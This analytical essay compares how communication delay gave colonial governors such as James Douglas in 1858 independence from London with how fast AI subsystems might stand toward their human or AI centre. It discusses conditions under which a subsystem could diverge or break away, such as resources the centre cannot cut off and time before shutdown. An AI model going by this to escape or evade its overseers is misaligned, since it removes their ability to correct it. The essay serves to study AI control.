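# Message delay relative to decision pace: comparing distant governors with fast AI systems

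## The claim that fast AI systems could face the delays of empires

Before the telegraph, an official in a far province of an empire often had to make decisions before consulting the capital, because events moved faster than the mail. Since 2011, a few writers on the future of computing have argued that very fast artificial minds would be in much the same position. A machine that makes a million decisions while a person makes one will make many more while it waits for an answer, even from across the same city. On this view, a large AI system could be about as hard to run from one place as an old empire was, even if its parts were not far apart.

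One well-documented case is that of James Douglas, governor of the British colony of Vancouver Island. Prospectors had found gold along the Fraser River on the mainland, and on 25 April 1858 a steamer from San Francisco brought 450 passengers, most of them miners on their way there. On 8 May Douglas wrote to the Colonial Office in London to ask whether he should restrain the immigration or let it take its course. His letter arrived on 25 June. Edward Bulwer Lytton, the minister for the colonies, replied on 1 July that Douglas must not keep foreigners out of the gold fields so long as they obeyed the law. Beyond that, Lytton wrote, the government "must leave much to your discretion". Douglas received the reply on 30 August, 114 days after he had asked. He had not waited for it to act. On the day he wrote to London he also issued a proclamation against boats that entered the river to trade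 without a licence, and he went on making and changing rules through the summer.

The correction of that proclamation came even later. Douglas reported it on 19 May, and officials in London wrote their notes on his report on 14 July. Two days later Lytton disallowed it, "if still in force", because it favoured the Hudson's Bay Company, a trading firm that Douglas also served and whose monopoly covered only trade with the Indigenous population. Lytton added that he knew things might have changed before his letter could arrive. Douglas replied on 30 September that later regulations had already replaced the proclamation. Officials in London dated their notes on this reply between 29 November and 9 December, about seven months after Douglas had issued the proclamation.

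### Terms

In this correspondence London is the *centre*, the party whose instructions ought to govern. In an AI setting the centre may be a human overseer or an AI process that coordinates others. A *subsystem* is a part of a larger AI system that makes its own decisions between messages, as Douglas did. *Reply time* runs from sending a report to receiving the answer. For the question of 8 May, it was 48 days out, six days of deliberation in London and 60 days back. The *message interval*, the time between one message and the next, can be much shorter. Lytton wrote to Douglas on 1, 16 and 31 July, so London could send new orders every fortnight or so, even though a single question took nearly four months to settle.

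*Decision pace* is the number of decisions a party makes per unit of time, once someone has said what counts as a decision. Multiplying it by reply time gives the quantity on which the whole comparison turns:

decisions per reply = reply time × local decision pace

In 114 days, a governor will have settled about four questions he would rather refer home if they arise once a month, and 114 if they arise once a day, even though the mail takes just as long in both cases. The usual reason to expect a high pace of decisions from artificial minds is *speed-up*, the number of times faster than a human a mind runs.

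Orders can also go out of date. *Staleness* is how far the world, or a model, has changed since the centre gathered the information behind an order. Lytton seems to have been well aware of this when, on 2 September, he advised Douglas to appoint gold commissioners "if you have not already done so".

Three more terms distinguish kinds of independence. *Discretion* is freedom to decide without first asking the centre. *Divergence* is a growing difference between the goals of a subsystem and those of the centre. *Defection* is knowingly acting against the centre's instructions or interests. Douglas plainly had discretion. Divergence is harder to judge. Lytton suspected him of using the Crown's powers for the company's benefit, while Douglas said that he had wanted legal control over a crowd of foreigners and had relied on an 1853 instruction from an earlier minister. Either explanation could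 account for the proclamation, and the only first-hand account of Douglas's motives is what he wrote to Lytton, who had just reprimanded him. There is little sign of defection, since Douglas promised to follow the instructions when they came and dropped the remaining rules that conflicted with them.

Acting before an answer comes can also have far heavier consequences. Unlike a licensing rule, which a minister could withdraw even by a late letter, a war could not be withdrawn by letter. According to Hansard, Joseph Chamberlain cited a despatch in the House of Commons on 11 March 1879 in which, he said, Sir Bartle Frere, the High Commissioner in southern Africa, gave his reasons for starting the Zulu War without waiting for the government's assent. The colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks-Beach, was "not quite prepared to endorse" that description of the despatch.

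### Who compared fast minds with empires

Keith Henson, an engineer active in the space settlement movement that followed the Apollo programme, asked how much communication delay a society can bear before it breaks into smaller units (Henson 2012, *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*). The article came out on 12 April 2012, according to his later repost of it to a mailing list (Henson 2024, *Upload/Download*). He was writing about uploads, human minds copied into computers, and expected rivalry to push them to run as fast as the hardware allowed. He estimated that at a million-fold speed-up, an exchange with the far side of the Earth would feel as if it took days. He concluded that the largest civilisation whose members could still talk to one another would be much smaller than the Earth.

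Henson's historical evidence is thin. He said that the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, but added in the same sentence that he was not sure how such examples apply to a world of uploads. He also based his size limit for a community on a demanding standard, that its members be able to converse as if by telephone. Messages between Douglas and Lytton took many orders of magnitude too long to meet that standard, yet both men belonged to one working empire, so a society could fail Henson's test and still be governable.

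A year earlier, in 2011, Jacob Cannell had proposed measuring the problem by the ratio of the communication delay between two places to the time a single thought takes. Where this ratio is high, he argued, new ideas and small changes of belief arise within a group faster than they spread to other groups, so cultures split and dialects become separate languages. Cheap, nearly instant communication lowered the ratio in the twentieth century, and Cannell thought the world had begun to converge as a result. Minds running a million times faster than ours would raise it again to roughly its level in Rome or in the United States before the Civil War.

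Cannell used "divergence" for culture in general, including language and belief, whereas here it means only a difference in goals. Rome, one of his examples, held its provinces for centuries with slow messengers, so a ratio in the Roman range cannot by itself be enough to break up a state. Cannell made his stronger prediction, that a world government would be unlikely or impossible, only for speed-ups about a thousand times higher.

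Anders Sandberg, who studied the long-term future at Oxford, considered force rather than messages. He wrote in 2018 that an empire fails if a province can entrench itself before troops arrive, and that faster local processing makes this problem worse. A province that thinks faster may need less time to prepare, while the troops' journey takes just as long. Sandberg's claim is therefore about defection, and it assumes that the province already wants to leave. Henson was asking when a society stops being one society, and Cannell was asking when its parts stop resembling each other, so a reader could accept any one of the three claims and reject the other two.

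### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, it needs four premises:

1. Delay made distant governors independent.
2. What did the work was delay relative to the pace of decisions, not delay in days or months.
3. Fast AI subsystems will have similar ratios over short distances.
4. The other conditions that turned delay into independence in empires also hold for AI.

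If all four are true, parts of an AI system in one building could become as independent of their centre as a colony was of its capital.

If delay gave governors their freedom, those with quick access to their capitals must have had less freedom than those without it, other things being equal. Douglas's case alone cannot show this, because other factors also gave him freedom. When he asked his question, the British government had no settled policy for the mainland, and the act that provided a government there received royal assent only on 2 August. In a single letter, Lytton gave both delay and ignorance as reasons for leaving decisions to Douglas. He could send nothing more definite by that mail, and he wanted Douglas to act on his "local knowledge and experience". Faster mail would have reduced the delay but perhaps not the ignorance, because a minister who can reach his governor in a minute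 may still know less than the governor does.

Delay does look like the main reason in an earlier episode. In December 1857 Douglas had issued a proclamation claiming the mainland's gold for the Crown, although his commission did not extend there. He argued that he was the only authority with a royal commission "within reach", and offered to let the proclamation lapse if the government disliked it. One official in London noted that it had no legal force until the Crown adopted it, but he thought the Crown should do so and praised Douglas for acting promptly along the lines his superiors had laid down. This is good evidence that distance gave Douglas discretion, but not that it changed what he wanted, so anyone using a premise about "independence" has to specify which of the two they mean.

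If delay matters relative to the pace of decisions, a governor's independence should change when events speed up, even if replies take just as long to arrive. Something like this happened on Vancouver Island. According to Princeton BC Museum's *BC 1858* (2023), one newcomer described Victoria, the island's main town, as a quiet village of about 800 people when he landed in 1858. On 1 July Douglas estimated that the colony and the river had gained 10,000 inhabitants in six weeks. Nothing suggests that his letters were travelling more slowly, but a wait that a village could have tolerated had become unworkable.

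Even so, the gold rush raised the stakes of each decision as well as the number of decisions, and evidence from one colony in one summer cannot separate the two effects. The rush sped up events around Douglas but not his thinking, whereas Henson and Cannell imagine a mind that speeds up while the physical world continues at its usual pace, so the governor's case applies to the machine only if the premise holds for both kinds of acceleration.

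**Similar ratios over short distances.** Whether short distances could produce an empire's ratio of message delay to decision time depends first on who the centre is. If it is a person, most of the reply time is human reading and thinking, so a subsystem in the same room can make thousands of decisions before it hears back. This needs no million-fold speed-up, but moving the machine closer would not shorten the delay. If the centre is an AI process of the same speed, its deliberation time shrinks too, and the remaining delay is the time signals take to travel and queue. The size of a planet, or a building, begins to cause delays like an empire's only in this second case.

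The count must also include only decisions that the centre's answer could affect. A commenter on Henson's article pointed out that Magellan's backers did not sit idle for the three years his expedition was away, and that a mind running a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects while it waited. If those projects raise no questions for the centre, they add to the subsystem's activity without making it more independent. Counting every step a processor takes would include all of them and produce enormous ratios that are a poor measure of control.

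Delay made governors independent only when other conditions also held. A governor could raise income on the spot, as Douglas did with a 10 per cent duty on goods entering the river, and sometimes had a second loyalty, as Douglas had to his company. He was also hard to replace, since a recall travelled by the same slow mail. At the end of July 1858 an official in London worried that Douglas would mistake one of Lytton's letters for his dismissal, and nobody there could have corrected the mistake for months. For the premise to hold, an AI subsystem would need a counterpart to each condition: resources the centre cannot cut off, goals that can come to differ from the centre's, and enough time before anyone can shut it down or overwrite it.

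Some conditions also kept governors from breaking away, and the premise has to account for them. Douglas asked London for a "small naval or military force" because he could not keep order with what he had, and he needed Parliament to make his acts lawful outside his own island. A subsystem that relied on its centre for electricity and hardware as heavily as Douglas relied on London for troops and legal standing could make any number of decisions while waiting for each reply and still be unable to break away.

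## How to measure delay in decisions

Let N stand for decisions per reply, T for reply time and r for the local decision pace:

N = T × r

If T is in days, r has to be in decisions per day, and N is a plain number.

The mail took up 108 of the 114 days that James Douglas waited in 1858. Faster ships would therefore have reduced N almost in proportion, while faster clerks in London would hardly have changed it.

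N rises when messages take longer to arrive or when the subsystem makes decisions faster. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a paper on the limits of machine intelligence, gives the example of a worker whose colleagues respond very slowly. To that worker, speeding up the colleagues would feel the same as being slowed down. If the subsystem, the centre and the messages all became ten times faster, N would not change. But signals cannot travel faster than light. Once they come close to that speed, only moving the two parties closer together shortens the trip, and any further increase in the subsystem's decision pace raises N.

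To compare a fast mind with a governor, it helps to convert the wait into time as the mind would experience it. Let s be the speed-up and h the number of decisions a human would make per day in the same post. Then r = s × h, and

N = (s × T) × h

The product s × T is the subjective reply time. For a mind sped up a thousandfold, a one-second wait lasts about 17 subjective minutes, and N is the number of decisions a human official would make in 17 minutes. This assumes that the fast mind has a thousand times as many decisions to make per second, which is doubtful when outside events prompt the decisions.

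The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same conversion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the passage. Bostrom wrote that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, and that at a million times human speed it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. His estimate of a thousand years is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is 913 years. His estimate for the teacup is somewhat high, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which multiplied by ten thousand is 75 minutes.

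Computer scientists have long used a similar ratio to define distributed systems. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) calls a system distributed if message delay is not negligible compared with the time between events in a single process. This definition does not depend on physical distance. Even a single computer can be a distributed system, because its processor, memory and input-output channels are separate processes that exchange messages.

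Lamport also defined one event as able to affect another only if it comes earlier in the same process or if a chain of messages leads from the first to the second. He called two events concurrent when neither can affect the other, whatever the clocks show. By this definition, everything London decided between 8 May and 24 June 1858 was concurrent with Douglas's letter of 8 May. Lamport added that until a message arrives, one process can know at most what the other was *planning* to do. So N counts the decisions that a fresh answer cannot reach, though earlier instructions from the centre may still guide some of them.

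### Delay, message interval and bandwidth

In July 1858 London wrote to Douglas about every 15 days. If it had kept up that pace, and every letter had taken 60 days to arrive, as the one of 1 July did, the newest letter Douglas had would have been 60 days old when it arrived and 75 days old just before the next one came. With weekly letters, the range would have been 60 to 67 days. With ships twice as fast and letters still every 15 days, it would have been 30 to 45 days. Writing more often could not have reduced the delay below 60 days without faster ships.

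Communications engineers call this quantity the "age of information". *Age of Information* (2020), a survey of the field, defines the age of an update as the current time minus its timestamp. Plotted against time, the age climbs steadily and drops whenever an update arrives. According to *Age of Information in Gossip Networks* (2023), frequent drops mean a high update rate, and the height of the curve just after a drop is the delay. Sending updates more often can increase the delay, because extra messages wait in a queue on a congested link. The receiver's knowledge can therefore become fresher if the sender writes less often, although writing too seldom also leaves the receiver out of date. *Information Latency* (2026), which covers the economics of the problem, concludes that neither average latency nor average update frequency is enough by itself to characterise an information system.

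A centre on Earth could therefore send a subsystem on Mars a new order every millisecond, and the subsystem would still wait at least six minutes for the answer to any question. The stream of orders would keep general policy as current as the distance allows, but it would not reduce N.

Age in days is also a rough guide to staleness, because a two-month-old letter can still be accurate if little has happened. Engineers have measures that allow for this. "Version age" does not rise while the source is unchanged, and the "age of incorrect information" measures how long the receiver's belief has been wrong. Both resemble N more than a count of days does, because they depend on what has changed during the delay.

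Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, affects only part of the reply time. *Bandwidth and Latency*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Delaware, divides the time a message takes into propagation (distance divided by signal speed), transmission (message size divided by bandwidth) and queueing. A one-gigabit file takes 1,000 seconds to put onto a megabit link and one second to put onto a gigabit link. Sending it to Mars at its nearest would take about 20 minutes over the first link and a little over three minutes over the second, and unlimited bandwidth would save only one more second.

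TidBITS's *Bandwidth and Latency* explains that adding links in parallel increases bandwidth but does not reduce latency. A second mail steamer on the same day would have doubled the number of letters that could be carried to Douglas, but none would have arrived sooner. Over short distances, bandwidth can matter more than latency. Propagation between two machines in one building takes less than a microsecond, so if a report to the centre contains gigabits of data, bandwidth determines most of the reply time.

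### What counts as one decision

N depends heavily on the unit. The table below gives N for reply times of 0.13 seconds, the time light takes to travel to the far side of the Earth and back, and 20 minutes, a mid-range value for Mars. A token is the short piece of text that a language model produces at each step. An agent step is one round in which an AI system chooses an action, such as running a command, and reads the result. The paces are illustrative assumptions, except for the neuron's, which is its peak rate.

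| What counts as a decision | Pace | N for 0.13 seconds | N for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of one neuron | 200 per second | 27 | 240,000 |
| Token | 100 per second | 13 | 120,000 |
| Agent step | one every 10 seconds | 0.013 | 120 |
| Policy decision | one per day | 0.0000015 | 0.014 |

For the same wait, the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 17 million. A link across the Earth is already slow if the unit is a token. A subsystem on Mars would usually have its answer long before the next policy question came up, so even that delay is short when measured in policy decisions.

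A fair comparison of delays uses the same unit on both sides, and one large enough for the centre to care how each decision turns out. Smaller units can make a short delay look like a colonial one. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom puts the peak rate of neurons at about 200 Hz and the clock rate of a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz, ten million times higher. A neuron that fired at its peak rate throughout Douglas's 114 days would fire about two billion times, and a processor completes two billion cycles in one second. By that count, a chip that waits a second for a message is as far from its centre as Vancouver Island was from London. But in his 114 days Douglas faced perhaps dozens of questions that he would rather have referred home, while the chip's second may have included no such questions. Lamport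 left the choice of unit to the application, so an event in his system can be the run of a whole subprogram or of a single machine instruction.

Anders Sandberg chose a small unit of time, the local processing cycle, because he wanted to know how large a computer can grow before its parts can no longer stay synchronized. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* compares L, the time a signal takes to cross the system, with t, the time one cycle takes. In a human brain, signals take between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds to cross, and neurons fire at up to about 100 Hz, so L/t is between about 0.1 and 10. In a microprocessor, signals cross the chip in about 0.3 nanoseconds and a cycle takes about one nanosecond, so L/t is about 0.3.

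Both values are fairly near one, and Sandberg asked how large a system can be while keeping its value there. A sphere of radius R with cycle time t, whose signals travel at the speed of light c, must satisfy R < tc/2. Nanosecond cycles limit the system to centimetres. A planet-sized system with a radius of 6,000 km needs cycles of at least 0.04 seconds, so it can run at no more than 25 Hz. These limits allow only for a one-way signal. If a part has to send a request and get the answer within one cycle, the limit becomes R < tc/4, and the planet-sized system slows to about 12.5 Hz.

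L/t is closely related to N. If the unit is one cycle and the centre answers instantly, a reply takes 2L, so N = 2L/t. But a high value is less serious for Sandberg than it would be for a colonial minister. It means that the parts cannot all act on the same information in every cycle, which is already true of the Web, his own example. A designer can then build a hierarchy in which each subsystem is synchronized internally and exchanges messages with the others on a slower timescale. Sandberg noted that such a system can move at a comfortable pace as a whole while the outside world seems frozen to its individual members. The calculation does not imply that the members stop following instructions.

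Heat makes very large machines even less unified. Sandberg considered a type of computing in which running at about 3 per cent of full speed cuts heat output to a thousandth. A machine that cools itself by radiation alone could then have a radius of 470 km instead of 470 metres. Its cycles are longer, so each region that stays synchronized can be about 32 times wider. But the whole machine is 1,000 times wider, so it contains about 32,000 times as many of these regions.

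Bostrom's remarks on latency look more favourable to large minds, because he held the delay fixed in milliseconds. He asked how big a system can be if a signal must get from any element to any other and back in under 10 milliseconds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, which limits a biological brain to about 0.11 cubic metres. The limit for an electronic system is about 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. (That volume fits signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, not the full speed.)

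The advantage disappears when delay is measured in cycles. A delay of 10 milliseconds lasts two firings for neurons at 200 Hz and 20 million cycles for processors at 2 GHz. Electronic signals are about 2.5 million times faster than nerve signals, but electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, so an electronic brain of human size that ran its components at full speed would have an L/t about four times higher than ours. Faster signals allow a machine to be much larger than a brain or to think much faster than one, but it cannot do both to the full and remain as closely connected.

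### Distances for conversation and for government

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of "ems", human brains emulated on computers, and argues that they can meet comfortably in virtual reality when signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. For ems at 1,000 times human speed, which he expects to be typical, this means a distance of at most 15 km. Light travels 15 km and back in 0.1 milliseconds, which such an em would experience as 0.1 seconds. Slower ems could interact across a whole city without moving their hardware.

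Henson was more lenient and allowed two subjective seconds for the round trip, as in a very long-distance telephone call. At a million-fold speed-up, minds could then be up to 300 metres apart, compared with 15 metres by Hanson's standard. Henson imagined a community spread over the surface of a sphere 300 metres across, with room for about 28 million minds. Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the sphere's diameter to a tenth and its population to a hundredth, so at a hundred-million-fold speed-up the sphere would hold only 2,800 minds.

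These limits apply to conversation. Government by letter becomes slow only at much greater distances. Douglas's 114 days are about five million times longer than Henson's two seconds. A mind with a million-fold speed-up would have to be about 1.5 million km from its centre, almost four times as far away as the Moon, before light-speed messages kept it waiting as long, by its own clock, as Douglas waited. For one of Hanson's typical ems, the distance would be about 1.5 billion km, roughly as far as Saturn. Across the wide range between the two limits, fast minds could not chat but could exchange letters much faster, by their own clocks, than London and Victoria did.

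### From milliseconds to light-minutes

The next table converts reply times into subjective time, assuming that the centre answers instantly and, except in the second row, that signals travel at the speed of light by the shortest route. The last column gives the speed-up at which each reply would seem to take six months, a round figure for a very distant colony. Using Douglas's 114 days instead would lower every number in that column by a little over a third.

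| Link | Round trip | Subjective wait at a million-fold speed-up | Speed-up at which it feels like six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres, inside a building | 0.67 microseconds | 0.67 seconds | 24 trillion |
| Any link with a 1-millisecond reply | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes | 16 billion |
| Far side of the Earth and back, 40,000 km | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days | 120 million |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 30 days | 6 million |
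| Mars at its nearest | 6 minutes | 12 years | 43,000 |
| Far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 63 years | 8,000 |
| Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 85 years | 6,000 |
| A spacecraft 10 light-years away | 20 years | 20 million years | 1/40 |

Delays of milliseconds resemble an empire's only at extreme thinking speeds, while delays over light-minutes do so at fairly modest ones. Bostrom's comparison of neurons with present-day processors gives a rough idea of these extreme speeds. If a mind gained the full factor of ten million between them, a 1-millisecond reply would feel like less than three hours, a reply from the far side of the Earth like 15 days, and one from the Moon like ten months. Henson thought that the limit might be a hundred million, at which a reply from across the Earth would feel like about five months. Under his assumptions, delays across a planet could therefore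 resemble an empire's, but only at the very highest speeds.

The version about a building is much harder to support, because a mind sped up 16 billion times would have to be tiny. Signals take up to 100 milliseconds to travel within a human brain. To keep the same proportion, the fast mind's signals would have to arrive in about six trillionths of a second, in which light travels about 2 millimetres. At a speed-up of 120 million, which the planet-sized version needs, the mind could be about 25 centimetres across, which is less of an obstacle.

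Signals travel more slowly through copper and glass fibre than light does through empty space, and packets may have to wait in buffers when traffic is heavy, as O'Reilly's *High Performance Browser Networking* explains. Ordinary fibre reduces the speed by about a third, which would lengthen the subjective wait for a reply from across the Earth from 1.5 days to about 2.3. Inside a building, the effect of equipment is far larger. A 1-millisecond reply over 100 metres takes 1,500 times as long as light would, so nearly all of the delay is queueing and processing, which engineers can reduce. If a subsystem in the same building waits for what feels like months, the likely cause is a slow centre rather than the speed of light.

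Over larger distances, delays can be long even for a mind that thinks at human pace. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting about hypothetical machine minds powered by stars or black holes. It gives the delay within such a mind as about 10 minutes around a star like the Sun, and days to years around a very large black hole. If the 10 minutes are for one direction, a mind running about 13,000 times faster than a human would experience the wait for a reply as six months. Around the black hole, the longest delays would take years even at human pace. Curtis and colleagues suggest that delay may matter more than the supply of power in determining whether the system acts as one mind or as a looser federation of smaller ones. This is a judgement from the workshop, not a calculated threshold, but the delays follow from the distances.

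### Errors in the earlier estimates

Several of Henson's figures differ from those in the table. For a million-fold speed-up, he gave a subjective round trip of three days to the other side of the Earth and two months to the Moon, both about twice too long. He gave 2,169 years for the far side of the Earth's orbit, which should be about 63, and repeated that figure when he reposted the article in 2024. Only his figure of 20 million years for a spacecraft 10 light-years away is correct.

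The error about the Earth's orbit matters most, because he used it to argue that two thousand years seemed a long response time for a single polity. The corrected figure of sixty-three years weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. It is still about 200 times as long as Douglas waited, and few officials who asked a question would still be in their posts when the answer came.

The difficulty with Jacob Cannell's measure is its historical comparison. He took one basic step of thought to last about a millisecond, the shortest interval between a neuron's firings, and likened a message delay of 10⁸ steps to Rome's. For a human, 10⁸ of these steps take about 28 hours, whereas letters between Rome and its distant provinces took weeks or months. Douglas's wait was about 10¹⁰ steps, a hundred times longer.

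Cannell's stronger prediction, about world government, holds up better because it at least starts from a delay of the right size. It concerned a billion-fold speed-up and a ratio approaching 10¹¹, equivalent to a delay of about three years, which is well beyond the delays of the British Empire in 1858.

All these estimates treat a mind's speed as fixed, but for a mind on a computer it is partly a choice. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) points out that such minds could make a long journey feel short by lowering the clock speed of their hardware. Hanson also expects ems to vary their speed, at a cost roughly proportional to it. An operator could keep N low in the same way. A subsystem on Mars could run at 43,000 times human speed while it had clear instructions and at human speed while it waited for an answer. It would then experience the shortest possible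 wait as six minutes instead of six months.

Speeding up the centre would help less. Hanson argues that strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because leaders could run faster than those they govern, but a faster leader shortens only the deliberation, not the time messages take to travel. Slowing the subsystem down reduces the amount of work it gets done, and doesn't help if the question concerns something urgent, such as a leak or an attack.

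## Which pace matters: the mind's or the world's

A leak spreads at the same rate however fast the mind watching it thinks. Decisions per reply doesn't measure that rate, because it multiplies reply time by how often the subsystem decides, not by how fast its surroundings change. In a colony the two paces were closely linked, since a governor had more to decide mainly when more was happening. An AI system can make decisions faster even when its surroundings change no faster. Testing the second premise, that delay matters relative to the pace of decisions, therefore requires changing one pace while keeping the other fixed.

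### Balancing a rod

A person who balances a rod on a fingertip sees it tilt and moves a hand a fraction of a second later, by which time the rod has tilted further. Short rods are harder to balance than long ones because they fall faster. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, describe the task with an equation for the tilt φ of a uniform rod of length L:

φ″(t) = aφ(t) − pφ(t − τ) − dφ′(t − τ), where a = 3g/(2L)

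Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and τ is the delay between seeing and acting. The numbers p and d set how strongly the hand responds to the rod's position and velocity. Without a response, the tilt grows roughly in proportion to e^(λt), where the growth rate λ is the square root of a.

To hold the rod up, p has to be greater than a, or gravity wins. But a strong response to old information pushes the rod when it is already on its way back, and the swings get larger. As the rod gets shorter or the delay gets longer, the range of workable values for p and d shrinks. It disappears when aτ² = 2, which gives the shortest rod that this kind of feedback can balance:

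L = (3/4)gτ²

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the shortest rod is 29 cm long. Doubling the delay makes it four times as long, about 1.2 metres.

Because λ² = a, the same limit is λτ = √2, or about 1.4, so balancing fails once the delay is longer than about two doubling times of the tilt. The limit applies to the delay multiplied by the rate at which errors grow. The formula does not include the number of decisions the controller makes per second.

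Kovacs and his co-authors tested the formula on 27 people, who moved a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick. The software drew every stick 23 cm tall, whatever its simulated length, so a longer stick differed only in how it moved. They added delays of up to 300 milliseconds and looked for the shortest stick each person could keep within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds. That length grew roughly as the square of the total delay, and a curve of this form fitted well for 21 of the 27 people. Everyone needed a longer stick than the theoretical minimum. This is unsurprising, because in the model a 10 per cent error in the strength of the response to position more than doubles the minimum.

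The equipment in this experiment also shows that deciding more often brings little further benefit once the interval between decisions is short compared with the delay. Before any delay was added, the total was about 392 milliseconds, made up of 270 for the average person's reaction and 122 for the machine. The screen refreshed 60 times a second, which accounted for about 8 of those milliseconds. An infinitely fast screen would have removed them and shortened the theoretical minimum by about 4 per cent.

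The (3/4)gτ² limit applies to a controller that reacts only to delayed position and velocity. A controller can also use the corrections it made during the delay to estimate where the rod is now. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* models human balancing with this "predictor feedback", while *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* found that people moving a cart along a track relied on delayed feedback instead. Prediction matters for government too, because a minister who forgets the orders still in the mail may correct the same fault twice.

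A good enough predictor can balance rods shorter than 29 cm, but it cannot foresee a new disturbance. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, derive a limit that holds for any controller. In the worst case, errors in what the person sees are multiplied by at least e^(λτ), where λ is the rate at which the rod's fall grows and τ is the delay, even if the person looks at the best part of the rod. For a light rod and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the factor is about 2 for a one-metre rod, 4 for a 29 cm rod and 11 for a 10 cm rod. These factors would be the same for a brain that ran a thousand times faster but still had a 0.2-second delay.

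The sign of the growth rate matters as much as its size. The same rod hanging downwards needs no skill, because gravity brings it back. Likewise, a colony whose troubles died down by themselves could have tolerated very slow mail. During the 114 days that James Douglas waited for his reply in 1858, a problem on Vancouver Island that doubled every month would have become about 13 times larger, while one that doubled every ten years would have grown by about 2 per cent.

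### How quickly an order goes out of date

Most of what a centre governs, such as prices, food stocks and river traffic, tends to vary around a usual level rather than move ever further from it like a falling rod. Let X be the deviation of such a quantity from its average, with variance V. Suppose that the correlation between values of X on successive days is ρ, and between values T days apart is ρ^T.

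The centre knows what X was T days ago and has to issue an order suited to its value today. Today's value consists of a part that the old value predicts and a part that has arisen since:

X(today) = ρ^T × X(T days ago) + new changes

The new changes are uncorrelated with the old value, so the variances add up: V = ρ^(2T)V + the variance of the new changes. The centre's best order follows the predictable part, and its expected squared error is what remains:

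expected squared error = V(1 − ρ^(2T))

The error is zero when information is fresh. As T grows, the error approaches V, the error of a centre that gets no reports and always assumes the average. Anders Sandberg remarked in 2018 that controllers can lose track of what they regulate. In this model they lose track gradually, as ρ^(2T) approaches zero.

A centre that treats an old report as current does worse, with an expected squared error of 2V(1 − ρ^T). This is greater than V once ρ^T falls below one half. If ρ is 0.99 per day, that happens when a report is 69 days old, and the centre would do better to ignore any report that old or older. Lytton avoided this mistake when he disallowed Douglas's proclamation only "if still in force".

 

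When an order arrives, the information behind it is one reply time old, so T can also stand for reply time here. The table starts with a reply time of 10 days, a ρ of 0.99 per day and a subsystem that makes one decision a day. It then shows the effect of speeding up different parts of this arrangement a thousandfold.

| What becomes 1,000 times faster | Decisions per reply | Centre's expected squared error |
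|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 18% of V |
| The subsystem's mind | 10,000 | 18% of V |
| The world | 10 | about 100% of V |
| The mind and the world | 10,000 | about 100% of V |
| The mind, the world, the messages and the centre | 10 | 18% of V |

Decisions per reply can overstate or understate how badly delay damages central control. Speeding up only the mind multiplies this ratio by a thousand but leaves the centre's orders as accurate as before. If only the world speeds up, the orders become worthless even though the ratio stays the same. The calculation assumes that the subsystem's own decisions do not alter X, which is often false.

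### Two paces

Orders become more stale when the world changes quickly. A subsystem that thinks quickly can also move further from its earlier beliefs and plans before the next message arrives.

Crops, weather and the orbits of planets keep their pace however fast anyone thinks. Other parts of the world, such as markets and shared software, consist largely of what minds do. If most traders in a market are fast AI systems, prices can respond to news as fast as those systems think. Shared software can likewise change as fast as AI programmers edit it.

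A mind running a million times faster than a human experiences a one-second wait for a reply as about 12 days. If it is managing something with a correlation of 0.99 from one calendar day to the next, the expected squared error of the reply is less than a millionth of V. If everything around it has also sped up a million times, the error is 21 per cent of V. The same subsystem could therefore receive nearly perfect orders from its centre about a wheat field, but poor ones over the same link about a market that has sped up with it.

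A subsystem can also make its own surroundings change quickly. An order about a piece of software may be out of date because the subsystem has already rewritten the software. The mind's pace and the world's pace are hard to separate in such work, but easier to separate in physical work, where motors, materials and chemical reactions limit how much a fast mind can change while it waits.

Even if nothing outside changes during the wait, a fast subsystem has more opportunities than a slow one to notice an ambiguity in its instructions, draw a new inference or abandon a plan. The centre's next order may suit outside conditions but be based on a plan that the subsystem has dropped. If the subsystem's beliefs drifted at random as it thought, the stale-order formula would apply to them too, with T replaced by the subjective reply time.

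A high decision pace gives a subsystem more opportunity to change its beliefs, but those beliefs may stay the same. A program that has solved an arithmetic problem gets the same answer when it runs again, and more thought about a fixed body of evidence may settle a question instead of reopening it.

The second premise therefore contains two claims, one about the world's pace and one about the mind's. The gold rush is relevant only to the claim about the world, but Henson's and Cannell's predictions depend on the claim about the mind.

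### Old information in large organisations

Delay can arise without distance, because it takes time to turn many reports into one decision. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled managers as information processors of limited capacity and studied the delay between an organisation's receiving information and acting on it. Extra managers can share the work, but even with an unlimited number, the time needed grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of items to be added up.

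*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) gives the example of a firm that must forecast the total demand of its four sales offices in every period. A manager can read one report per period, so a manager working alone produces a total that is four periods old. If two managers read two reports each and one then adds the other's subtotal, the total is three periods old, which is the minimum possible.

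Delegation also has a drawback, because a manager reading a subordinate's summary is not reading fresh figures. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to choosing between today's newspaper and a summary of the past five days' news. They prove that a single manager should make each forecast, even if other managers would work for nothing, when the quantities are independent and each follows the kind of process described above, with a correlation of √½ (about 0.71) or less from one period to the next.

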